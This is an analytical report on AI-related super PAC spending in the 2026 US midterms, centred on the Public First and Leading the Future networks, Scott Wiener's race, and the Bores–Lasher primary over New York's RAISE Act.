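In 2022, one man supplied about 95% of Protect Our Future's money. The Public First network has no comparable known donor. Amodei's $1 million is less than 4% of what the network's super PACs received. But one or two people could have given most of the $24.3 million from undisclosed donors, so the network may depend more on a few donors than it appears to. Unions and progressive organisations, which had no role in Protect Our Future, gave part of the other pro-regulation groups' money.

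The money also comes from a different source. Bankman-Fried spent the deposits of FTX's customers, and nobody has accused the donors of 2026 of giving away other people's money. Many of the known donors work for AI companies, and some probably owe much of their wealth to those companies' shares, so they would lose money if the companies did badly. Campaign Legal Center notes that Anthropic is worth close to $1 trillion and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Once staff can sell their shares easily, they may have far more to give in 2028.

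Public First's super PACs are less open than Protect Our Future was. Protect Our Future named its main donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, and voters in Oregon knew about him before they voted. Public First's super PACs named only their own nonprofit, Public First Action, as the source of most of their money. Bankman-Fried's straw donations were far worse than Public First Action's secrecy, which is legal as far as anyone has shown.

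Some of the 2026 donors have a more direct stake in the policy than Bankman-Fried did. He had no obvious way to profit from pandemic prevention, and people were instead suspicious of his interest in crypto rules. Amodei and his colleagues are paying to influence the regulation of their own industry. Anthropic argues that its proposals would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, while critics suspect it of seeking rules that suit its business. Cohen has no known stake of this kind, and the unions have a different one because AI may replace some of their members.

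### Ties to effective altruism

The links to effective altruism are better documented for 2022 than for 2026. Bankman-Fried was a well-known member of the movement, and staff at its organisations openly raised money for Flynn. For 2026, the best evidence is Transformer's report that the early named donors to Public First's super PACs included people linked to effective altruism and to the San Francisco Bay Area's AI safety community. Some effective altruists also publicly urged others to support Bores.

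FEC reports list a donor's employer and occupation, but not whether the donor is an effective altruist. A job at Anthropic is weak evidence of that, because many people who work on AI safety are not effective altruists. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the movement's main funders, is not among the large donors that Citation Needed names. He or other donors from the movement could have given to Public First Action without the public knowing, but there is no public evidence that they did.

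The evidence therefore doesn't show that effective altruists fund the pro-regulation side as a whole. The claim is especially weak for Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, whose known backers are mostly unions, progressive groups, tech workers and Democratic donors. Larsen made his fortune in crypto, as Bankman-Fried did, but that doesn't connect him to effective altruism.

The groups' support for candidates also only partly carries over from 2022. Jobs and Democracy spent about $1.6 million to support Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, whom Protect Our Future had also backed. In Florida, Protect Our Future had helped elect the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, but Defending Our Values spent more than $850,000 to support Scott Singer, his Republican opponent in 2026. Leading the Future supported Moskowitz.

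## How the groups pick races and write advertisements

Groups funded by donors on either side of the AI dispute have tried four approaches to choosing among several hundred races: electing a specialist, punishing a candidate for writing a law, backing likely winners, and attacking candidates who receive the other side's money. Until the summer of 2026, they mostly supported candidates rather than attacking them. By 22 June they had spent $47.1 million on 71 candidates, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker of FEC data. Only $8.7 million of that paid for attacks, and Leading the Future spent nearly all of it against Alex Bores.

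### Electing a specialist: Scott Wiener

Most members of Congress vote on AI bills that somebody else wrote. A member who understands the subject can also draft bills, find loopholes in rival bills and answer colleagues' questions, so one specialist could have more influence than several members who only vote. Protect Our Future hoped Carrick Flynn would be that specialist, but his defeat showed the weakness of backing AI experts, who are often unknown to voters. Donors can avoid this problem by backing politicians who have already written AI laws, but there are very few of them.

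Scott Wiener was the best known. As a California state senator he wrote SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, a milder Wiener bill that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

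In 2026 Wiener ran for Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco, California's 11th District. California sends the top two candidates from its June primary to the November ballot regardless of party, and Wiener's opponent was another Democrat, the city supervisor Connie Chan, whom Pelosi endorsed. This general election offered outside donors the same advantages as a primary, because the seat was safe for Democrats and voters couldn't choose by party label. In *The House Districts Where Democrats Are Still Fighting Each Other*, Dayen (2026) compares such California races to the primary fights between left and centre elsewhere.

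In October Public First Action gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener, on top of earlier help. That gift alone may have been more than all the money Chan's campaign had (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). The news broke on the day of a debate, where Wiener said he was the only candidate who had regulated AI. Chan asked how voters could trust him to "regulate AI with integrity, and not just placate the industry" (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*).

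Money from people who wanted stricter AI rules had made Wiener, the author of California's AI law, look like the industry's candidate. His supporters could answer that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from spending its gifts on candidates, so the $3 million should have come from other donors. But nobody outside the group knows who those donors are, and the explanation is too long for a debate.

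Two days later, Political Wire's *Democrat Is Pushing the Limits of Super PAC Coordination* (2026) quoted a Washington Sun report that Wiener's campaign was coordinating directly with a super PAC called Families for an Affordable San Francisco. The two shared staff, a pollster, a fundraising consultant and a headquarters. The coordination rules mainly concern advertising, and in 2024 the FEC advised that a group may coordinate door-to-door canvassing with a campaign. Wiener's campaign and the super PAC may have relied on that advice.

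Wiener won (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) reported that his side had spent at least $18 million and Chan's $5 million. Public First Action's October gift was therefore at most a sixth of his side's money, and without it his side would still have had about three times as much as Chan's. His experience and early start also helped.

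Chan also wanted to rein in AI, though she and Wiener disagreed about how (Pho, 2026, *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*). The donors would probably have had a vote for regulation whichever of them won, but with Wiener they gained a member who has already taken two AI bills through a legislature.

### Punishing the author of a law

A group that wants to stop AI laws can attack a legislator who writes one to discourage others from doing the same. Leading the Future did this to Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. According to a news article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, it spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had pushed for a stronger version of the act than the one that became law. Governor Kathy Hochul had got lawmakers to soften the reporting duties and penalties, which brought the act closer to California's law. Leading the Future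 then supported the final act but still opposed Bores.

That makes the warning ambiguous. A legislator who watched the race might conclude that writing any AI law is dangerous, or only that compromising early is wise. The attack also did nothing to ensure that the winner would be friendlier to the industry. By June the network had attacked almost no one else, which weakened the threat.

### Backing likely winners: Valerie Foushee

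The cheapest way for a group to gain allies in Congress is to help candidates who are likely to win. The new member remembers the help and takes the group's calls, and the group can point to a long list of victories. But a candidate who would have won anyway owes little to any group, and the other side can win the same goodwill by supporting the same candidate. A member whom both networks had helped couldn't give both what they wanted on preemption.

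Valerie Foushee's seat in North Carolina shows how donors can misjudge who is likely to win. Her district, around Durham and Chapel Hill, is safely Democratic. The seat was open in 2022, and Protect Our Future spent about $1 million to help her win the primary. A super PAC of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC spent roughly twice as much. Her main opponent was Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner who had worked on Bernie Sanders' 2016 presidential campaign. Foushee won with 46% to Allam's 37%, on the same day that Flynn lost in Oregon.

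Allam challenged Foushee again in March 2026. Foushee was now a sitting member of Congress and a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, so the pro-regulation side had a reason to support her besides her chances of winning. Jobs and Democracy, the Public First network's super PAC for Democrats, spent about $1.6 million on her. Apart from Bores, only Foushee and Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican, received more than $1 million in support from groups sceptical of AI, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

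| Foushee's primary | Spending by donors worried about catastrophic risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, open seat | About $1 million, Protect Our Future | Won by 9 points |
| 2026, incumbent | About $1.6 million, Jobs and Democracy | Won by about 1 point |

The margin was so small that the advertising could have decided the race, but so could almost any other factor. If Public First's preferred candidate had narrowly lost, the new member would have been someone the group had just spent money to defeat.

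Critics on the left objected to the money in both years. In 2022 a crypto billionaire and a pro-Israel group had helped the more moderate candidate beat a progressive who had far less outside support. In 2026 a network whose best-known funder was an AI company helped a candidate who was shaping her party's AI policy. Allam's supporters saw this as an industry choosing its own regulator. Public First would reply that it wants strict rules and that Anthropic's gifts could not be spent on the campaign. But Allam was no ally of the AI industry either, so a donor who cared only about AI rules had less at stake in the choice between the two candidates than one might assume from the $1.6 million.

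### Attacking candidates who take the other side's money

This approach hardly existed in June, when the FEC tracker showed $98,000 of spending against Republicans. By the end of October, according to Rouhandeh, groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and a little under $1 million attacking Democrats.

Guardrails Alliance spent money against Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina's 1st District whom Leading the Future supported. *The AI Election* (2026), a survey of Democratic advertising by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, includes an advertisement that attacked her for having an AI super PAC's support. Buckhout lost, but so did many Republicans without AI money. Gage notes that Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that day.

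Guardrails Alliance had some evidence that the attack would work. It paid the polling firm Data for Progress to survey over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states. About three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew that an AI super PAC had helped, according to Bot Mutiny. Polls like this exaggerate the effect because respondents consider one fact on its own, and many who disapprove of the money will still vote for their party.

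Another drawback is that Guardrails Alliance could use this approach only in races where Leading the Future had already spent. If a rival shifts its spending to safe seats, the only targets left are candidates who are almost certain to win. Defeating a candidate for taking AI money also does not commit the winner to any particular AI law.

### The subjects of the advertisements

These groups' advertisements often did not mention AI, so voters who saw them would often not have known it was involved. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative organisation Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for or against candidates in the midterms. The examples come from Google's Ads Transparency Center, a public archive of political advertisements searchable by sponsor, and from a search covering 1 January to 23 October 2026. Koltai also used FEC filings to trace the sponsors' money.

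An archive of online video misses most of what voters see on broadcast television and in the mail, but reporters who looked at the groups' wider advertising found the same pattern. The first AI-funded advertisements in Texas and North Carolina dealt with immigration enforcement, Trump and health care, according to a version of an NBC News story. In Oregon, one for the Democrat Val Hoyle praised her for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs". ArcaMax, which published that example, called the wording so generic that an AI might have written it.

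The names of the committees gave little away either. "Jobs and Democracy" and "American Mission" could belong to almost any cause.

Both networks also paid for messages for and against Trump. Advertisements by Leading the Future's affiliates praised a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA and a Texas Republican for being a MAGA warrior. Koltai found that the pro-regulation network's messages also supported or criticised Trump depending on which party's voters they were aimed at. In Texas, that network's Defending Our Values advertised for De La Cruz, and its Jobs and Democracy advertised for the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI.

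Like other political advertisers, the groups invoked Trump. He was mentioned in 55% of broadcast television ad airings in House and Senate races from January 2025 onward, and in more than 70% of those for Republican candidates, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026). A group that wants a Republican to win a primary will usually praise the candidate's loyalty to Trump, while its sister committee will praise a Democrat's opposition to him. The donor pays for both and does not care which argument is used, but voters and party officials who see the advertisement for the other party's candidate may object.

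### Why they leave out AI

When the campaign began, most voters had stronger feelings about prices, immigration and Trump than about AI policy. This gave the groups a reason to advertise on subjects other than AI, because an advertisement works by reminding people of something they already care about. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said the debate over AI was still in its infancy and would change over future elections, according to Political Bytes (2026).

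The groups also need a grateful winner, whether or not voters agree with them about AI, and the surest way to get one is to run whatever message helps the candidate most. Other politicians can learn who paid for the ads from FEC reports and the press, so a deterrent campaign can frighten legislators about AI bills even if its ads are about health care. Some critics call this dishonest.

By the autumn the first reason had become much weaker. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements about data centres. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) gives a spending figure in its title. Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which campaigns used messages about holding tech companies to account. It had found only two advertisements that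 mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. It argues that campaigns test messages before paying to air them, so this many would not have chosen the subject unless it worked. Tech Oversight wants Democrats to keep using the message, but its point about testing is sound.

An NBC exit poll that Gage cites found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Much of this concern was about electricity bills and local building projects rather than catastrophic risk. Still, by October a pro-regulation group could have mentioned AI safety without losing its audience's interest. Leading the Future had more reason to avoid the subject, because the voters who cared about AI mostly disliked its side.

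Pro-regulation groups lose more when their advertisements don't mention AI. Suppose a candidate wins after $1 million of advertising about drug prices. The new member can't tell colleagues that the district voted for AI safety rules, because the campaign never raised them. If the member later stops supporting those rules, no voter will feel betrayed. The advertisements also taught the public nothing about the risk that worried the donors. A group that opposes new laws loses less, because it can get what it wants if Congress does nothing and the public never thinks about AI.

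Wiener's race was an exception because he and Chan argued about AI in public, and even their canvassers had to learn how to answer voters' questions about it. He can reasonably say that San Francisco voters knew his views on AI when they voted.

### The shortage of money in contested general elections

Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to general election races that either party could win, according to an analysis for The Intercept by Sledge. The analysis used FEC records and independent ratings of the races, a little over a week before the vote. Bot Mutiny's summary gives more of the figures:

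| Direct spending up to 26 October 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Primaries, both networks | $50.7 million |
| General election, Leading the Future | $7.4 million |
| General election, Public First | $1.1 million |
| **Total** | **$59.2 million** |

The networks spent about $3 million of their $59.2 million, or 5%, on contested general election races. The share was small mostly because they had spent 86% of their money before the general election began. About a third of the remaining $8.5 million went to contested races.

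The figure depends on which spending is counted and which races are rated as contested. Public First Action gave its $3 million for Wiener to another group rather than spending it directly. That race is also between two Democrats, so it can't change which party holds the seat. Sledge's analysis treated the South Carolina Senate race as Leading the Future's only contested one, while Gage counts three, adding Buckhout's House race and Aaron Flint's in Montana. The two main networks' totals also leave out Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which sought out close races.

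Sledge's explanation is that the networks realised how much the public had turned against AI. The Senate race in South Carolina supports this. Leading the Future and other industry groups spent $4.5 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who had taken over her late brother Lindsey's seat in July. A group supporting Democrats then ran an advertisement that called her "Data Center Darline" and said data centres were funding her campaign. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, used the nickname constantly and won, in a state that Republicans normally win easily.

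But backlash doesn't explain why Public First spent only $1.1 million on the general election, since its position was popular. Even without a backlash, a single-issue donor has good reasons to prefer primaries. A group that needs votes from both parties risks making enemies if it helps one of them win the majority, and in a general election its advertisements compete with those of much richer party committees. Public First's spokesman told The Intercept that the group was still trying to support "strong advocates for AI regulation", which doesn't explain the low spending.

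Leading the Future has offered a third explanation, that it is saving money for later elections. After the vote, it called its work "a multi-cycle effort" and pointed to 2028. This is possible, since it had a large reserve, but a group that had just lost its contested races would probably say so whatever its plan had been.

Both networks preferred primaries from the start, which probably explains most of the 5% figure. But that preference can't fully explain Leading the Future's choices. The crypto groups whose strategy it copied had attacked Sherrod Brown in a contested general election in 2024. Two years later, Leading the Future had the money to try something similar on a smaller scale but mostly chose safe seats. The most likely reason for that change is the dislike of AI that Sledge describes.

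## The 2026 New York primary where both sides spent

Leading the Future and Public First each spent more on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District than on any other race, and they were on opposite sides. The district covers the Upper West Side, the Upper East Side and midtown Manhattan. Jerry Nadler, who had been in Congress since the early 1990s, announced in September 2025 that he would retire. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June 2026 effectively decided who would succeed him.

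Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly from the Upper East Side, joined the race in October 2025. He has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at the data company Palantir, which he says he left over its work for immigration enforcement. His main rival was Micah Lasher, an Assembly member from the Upper West Side who had worked for Nadler, Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul. The other well-known candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican who wanted to impeach Trump.

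### The RAISE Act

Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

These companies must publish a detailed safety plan, follow it, review it every year and justify any change within 30 days, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The plan must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and uses outside evaluators. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

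Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, according to PolicyRisk. A new state office, funded by fees on the developers, will enforce the act.

The legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of it, then negotiated a compromise with the sponsors.

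| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Version agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

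The biggest change was the removal of the ban. A company must still follow its own safety plan, but the act no longer sets a standard that models must meet before release. The sponsors kept some provisions that go beyond California's law, which gives companies 15 days to report most incidents. In their announcement, they presented the $3 million fine as another improvement on California's law, although their own bill had set it at $30 million.

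Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amending bill, posted on the New York State Senate's website, replaced the original text with the compromise. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company had to comply with it during the campaign.

### Leading the Future's attack

In mid-November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the act, Leading the Future announced that it would oppose Bores. Bores said the network's donors had pledged $10 million to stop him. Newsday (2026) reported that the network described his views as extreme even after it had accepted the amended act.

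Its affiliate Think Big paid for the advertisements. An early one attacked Bores for adding to a patchwork of state AI rules. By June, Think Big was telling voters that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The network had probably concluded that Manhattan Democrats would not reject a candidate for supporting AI regulation, but might if they thought a company controlled him.

Bores made the attacks central to his campaign. He told voters that Trump's biggest donors were afraid of him, and promised that in Congress he would regulate AI and send payments to Americans who lost their jobs to it. He warned in an opinion piece for The Nation that if the advertisements defeated him, "a chilling effect" would reach every legislature in the country, according to Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*. The Verge reporter Tina Nguyen compared his rise to the Streisand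 effect, in which trying to suppress something makes it famous.

The attention may also have helped him raise money. At the start of 2026 he led the field in fundraising, although most of his money came from outside the district. Lasher had the highest share of local donations. City & State (2026) reported that Lasher's campaign manager joked, "we're gonna get crushed in those Berkeley election districts". Many AI safety researchers live in Berkeley, California.

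By early June, employees of five large technology companies had given Bores about $357,000, roughly a tenth of what his campaign had raised. Anthropic's staff gave the most, $186,000, but Transformer also counted $57,500 from employees of OpenAI, whose president was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores.

### How the spending grew

Jobs and Democracy, Public First's super PAC for Democrats, entered the race in February with $450,000. Think Big had spent $1.1 million against Bores by then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

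| Date of the count | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $0.45 million (Jobs and Democracy only) |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.5 million |
| After the primary | $8.15 million | $19.26 million |

Leading the Future had a clear spending lead for the first few months, but the pro-regulation groups had overtaken it by early June. They spent almost $14 million, over 70% of their total, in the last three weeks. Leading the Future also spent about half of its total in those weeks.

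Much of the money spent defending Bores came in response to the attack on him. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who pledged $3.5 million to help Bores, told Newsday that his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" against candidates who wanted regulation.

### Anthropic becomes an issue

Bores had presented himself as the candidate AI money was trying to stop, but other AI money was now supporting him, so his rivals could turn that argument against him. At a televised debate on 4 June, Lasher said Bores was telling voters "half the story" by talking about the AI company against him and leaving out Anthropic and Larsen. Schlossberg said Bores' proposals for regulation would be "a dream come true" for tech companies. *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that three of the five advertisements in the commercial break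 that followed were about Bores. Think Big's came first, followed by two supporting him, one of which used a robotic voice to play an AI super PAC "designed to destroy Alex Bores".

Schlossberg also accused Bores of being caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the fight was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who didn't. He had support from New York's teachers' union as well as from AI safety advocates. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson told Newsday that the group had raised $30 million before Anthropic gave it anything, and called the contest "two philosophical movements fighting it out".

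Lasher was wrong if he meant that Anthropic itself was paying for the campaign, given the restriction on its gift. But voters could reasonably ask about gifts from Anthropic's employees and about Jobs and Democracy's unnamed donors.

Many reporters also treated the race as a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that the two companies had spent that sum themselves. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) listed OpenAI among the winners on primary night, although the company had not funded Leading the Future.

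Less is known about what voters thought. The New Yorker talked informally to people in the district and found them concerned about the cost of living, Israel, Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party, according to a summary by XOOMAR. Nationally, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but ranked only 29th out of 39, Rogelberg reported. Many voters may have had no opinion about Anthropic and just heard from several candidates that tech money was behind Bores.

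### The result and what it cost

Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes, 38.9% to 34.9%. An earlier count, reported just after the primary, had Lasher ahead 39.1% to 35.0%. Schlossberg came third with 11%, followed by the scientist Nina Schwalbe with 7% and Conway with 6%.

| Outside spending | Amount | Votes | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Bores | $19.26 million | 37,637 for Bores | $512 |
| For Lasher | About $10 million | 41,940 for Lasher | About $238 |
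| Against Bores | $8.15 million | 70,253 for anyone else | $116 |

The AI figures come from FEC data in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Public First spent about $13 million of the money for Bores, and most of the rest came from Larsen's super PAC, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent the $10 million for Lasher.

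Including the money each campaign had raised by 3 June, the cost was about $609 per vote for Bores and $301 for Lasher. Carrick Flynn's supporters had spent just under $1,100 per vote in Oregon. The figure for Leading the Future isn't comparable with the other two, because its advertisements opposed Bores without recommending anyone else, and most of the 70,253 people who voted for other candidates would have done so anyway.

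Published totals for this race range from $12 million to more than $40 million because they come from different dates and count different spending. AI Directory's early count of $12 million in outside spending included $4.3 million from Bloomberg's super PAC, which went on to spend more than twice that. The often-quoted $27 million covers only the AI groups' spending for and against Bores and excludes Bloomberg's $10 million. Gizmodo reported more than $40 million for all outside groups, but also cited a figure of $26 million for advertising alone from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political ads.

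Pledges add to the confusion about how much was spent. In his statement after losing, Bores said a few rich people had spent over $10 million to make an example of him. Leading the Future's donors had pledged about that much, but its filings show $8.15 million in spending.

### What the polls can show

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which supports AI safety laws, thinks the attack helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress.

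The published polls of the main candidates can't confirm this, because they begin in February 2026, almost three months after Leading the Future announced its campaign. The earliest put Bores at 9%. Later polls showed much higher support for both Bores and Lasher.

| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, 22–25 February | 11% | 6% | 23% | 36% |
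| Public Policy Polling, 26–27 February | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| GQR, 25 February – 2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| Hart, 9–13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| Hart, 6–9 May | 21% | 20% | 17% | 28% |
| GQR, 12–14 May | 26% | 23% | 14% | 20%, including other candidates |
| Emerson, 16–17 May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
| **Result, 23 June** | **35%** | **39%** | **11%** | – |

The first three polls took place within nine days of each other, but one put Bores at 20% and the other two at 11%. Public First Action released the 20% poll, which had him in the lead. The other two came from Leading the Future and Conway's campaign, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Campaigns and super PACs can withhold polls they dislike, and pollsters differ in whom they count as a likely voter. The increase from 11% in the first poll to 20% in the second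 may therefore not reflect a real rise in support for Bores.

Comparing each pollster's results with its own earlier ones is safer. In GQR's polls, Bores rose 15 points between late February and mid-May, and Lasher rose 12. In Hart's, Bores rose 2 points between March and May, and Lasher rose 6. No AI group was attacking Lasher, so a backlash can't explain his gains. Much of the increase for both men probably came from undecided voters and former Schlossberg supporters.

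The polls are even weaker evidence of the late spending's effect. Emerson's poll in mid-May had Lasher 2 points ahead, within the margin of error, and he won by 4. The groups supporting Bores spent most of their money between the poll and the election, and he gained no ground on Lasher. But Leading the Future and Bloomberg's super PAC were spending heavily in the same weeks, so the advertising for Bores may have had no effect or may have prevented a much bigger defeat.

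### Who could claim the result

Leading the Future had set out to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost. NOTUS called his defeat one of the network's first victories in a competitive election. The network's statement was muted, which Calvin took as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. It may also have seen no reason to celebrate the winner, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

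The attack could have decided the result. Bores would have won if 2,152 people, 2% of those who voted, had chosen him instead of Lasher, and an $8 million campaign might well change that many votes. But if Leading the Future had stayed out, Bores would also have gone without the publicity and much of the $19 million that came in to defend him, so nobody can say whether he would have done better.

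The Verge concluded, according to AInauten's summary, that the AI groups had fought to a draw. There is a good case for this on policy. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, but Lasher had co-sponsored the act and also supported a moratorium on building data centres. When an interviewer asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, he could not.

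The result was awkward for Public First too. Before the vote, Carson called Lasher "very good on AI issues" and told Newsday, "We win either way." If he was right, about $13 million went toward electing one supporter of regulation over another. Bores knew more about AI and had made it his main subject, but the difference between him and Lasher was much smaller than the difference between him and an opponent of AI rules. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it elected a champion of AI regulation. He thought both networks were also sending a signal to other politicians.

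A simpler explanation is that Lasher was the stronger candidate and had influential supporters, with endorsements from Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg. In March, he was already the clear favourite in prediction markets, though some polls had him in single digits. He won the Upper West Side comfortably, as expected of Nadler's chosen successor. More surprisingly, he also won many precincts on the Upper East Side, where Bores was a sitting legislator. Bores did best in younger neighbourhoods such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

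Bloomberg's money alone is a weaker explanation, because the groups supporting Bores spent nearly twice as much. Together, Bloomberg's super PAC and Leading the Future spent about $18 million to help Lasher or hurt Bores, close to the $19 million spent for Bores. If the two sides' ads were about equally effective, they largely cancelled out, and Lasher most likely won because of his endorsements and local support. This is a guess, since attack ads may work better or worse than positive ones. Moore (2026), in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores's chances.

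### What Bores and Lasher said afterwards

Bores told his supporters that he hadn't entered the race "to make a point about AI", but that some of the most powerful people in the world had decided to make an example of him. In a written statement, he argued that their plan had failed because it showed "just how ready people are to push back".

In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. According to Rogelberg, Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores. He won the general election in November with about 77% of the vote and will take his seat on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act comes into force.

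## How far the money changed who won

Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores and he lost, but nobody can say how he would have done without that spending. Any single race has this problem, so political scientists have tried to get around it by comparing many races or running experiments.

### What research says about campaign spending

Candidates who spend more usually win, but that doesn't show that the spending worked. Donors like to back winners, so a popular candidate raises more money. Sitting members raise the most when they are in danger of losing, which can make their spending look useless or even harmful.

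In a 1994 study of House elections from 1972 to 1990, the economist Steven Levitt looked only at pairs of candidates who ran against each other more than once. The candidates' talents and the district's politics stay much the same from one contest to the next, so a change in spending is a more likely cause of a change in the result. Levitt found that spending an extra $100,000, about $250,000 in today's money, raised a candidate's share of the vote by at most a third of a percentage point.

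In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. Most tested the effect of canvassing, phone calls or mail on randomly chosen voters. In general elections, their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and campaign mail is unlikely to change that. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures.

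Few of those experiments tested television advertising, on which super PACs spend much of their money. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) compared neighbouring counties that saw different amounts of political advertising because they were in different television markets. Advertising changed some votes at every level in elections from 2000 to 2018, but its effects were much larger in races for lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates, than in presidential races.

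After Carrick Flynn's defeat, effective altruists debated Adam Bonica's 2017 study of early fundraising. Bonica found that the candidate who raises the most usually wins a contested primary, and that money raised early is an especially good predictor. Candidates who start far behind often drop out within 90 days. Early money also attracts party organisations and professionals, whose help brings in more money. Bonica warned that the pattern may partly reflect donors choosing candidates who were going to win anyway.

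One effective altruist applied Bonica's results to Oregon. Flynn had about 90% of the money if his super PACs are included, which by Bonica's curve should have given him roughly an 85% chance of winning. He got half as many votes as the winner. A single defeat can't refute an 85% forecast, but the comparison is also flawed because Bonica measured money that candidates had raised themselves. A thousand gifts to a campaign are a sign that many people like the candidate, but a super PAC's $10 million may come from one person. The same effective altruist suspected that most of the benefit comes from a modest sum at the start, enough to keep a campaign going.

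If these studies apply to 2026, AI money should have mattered most in open primaries with little-known candidates. In November it should have mattered only where the result was very close.

### How much the AI groups spent

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from $72 million to $110 million. Gage uses the lowest, from Transformer's tracker. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a higher total from Molly White's tracker.

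| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Independent expenditures that AI-focused super PACs on both sides had reported to the FEC by 6 November |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending in 68 House and Senate seats, as White classifies the groups |
| Over $63 million | Public First's own figure for its spending |
| $110 million | Bloomberg's total, probably close to everything the two main networks paid out |

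White counts about $2 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a group that supports Republicans and is friendly to the AI industry. Transformer probably leaves this out of its total. The rest of the gap between the two trackers may come from differences in how they classify other committees and when they record payments.

Public First's figure is higher than the $44.4 million that all the pro-regulation super PACs together had reported. It can be right only if it includes spending that doesn't count as an independent expenditure, such as the nonprofit's issue ads and its $3 million gift to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener.

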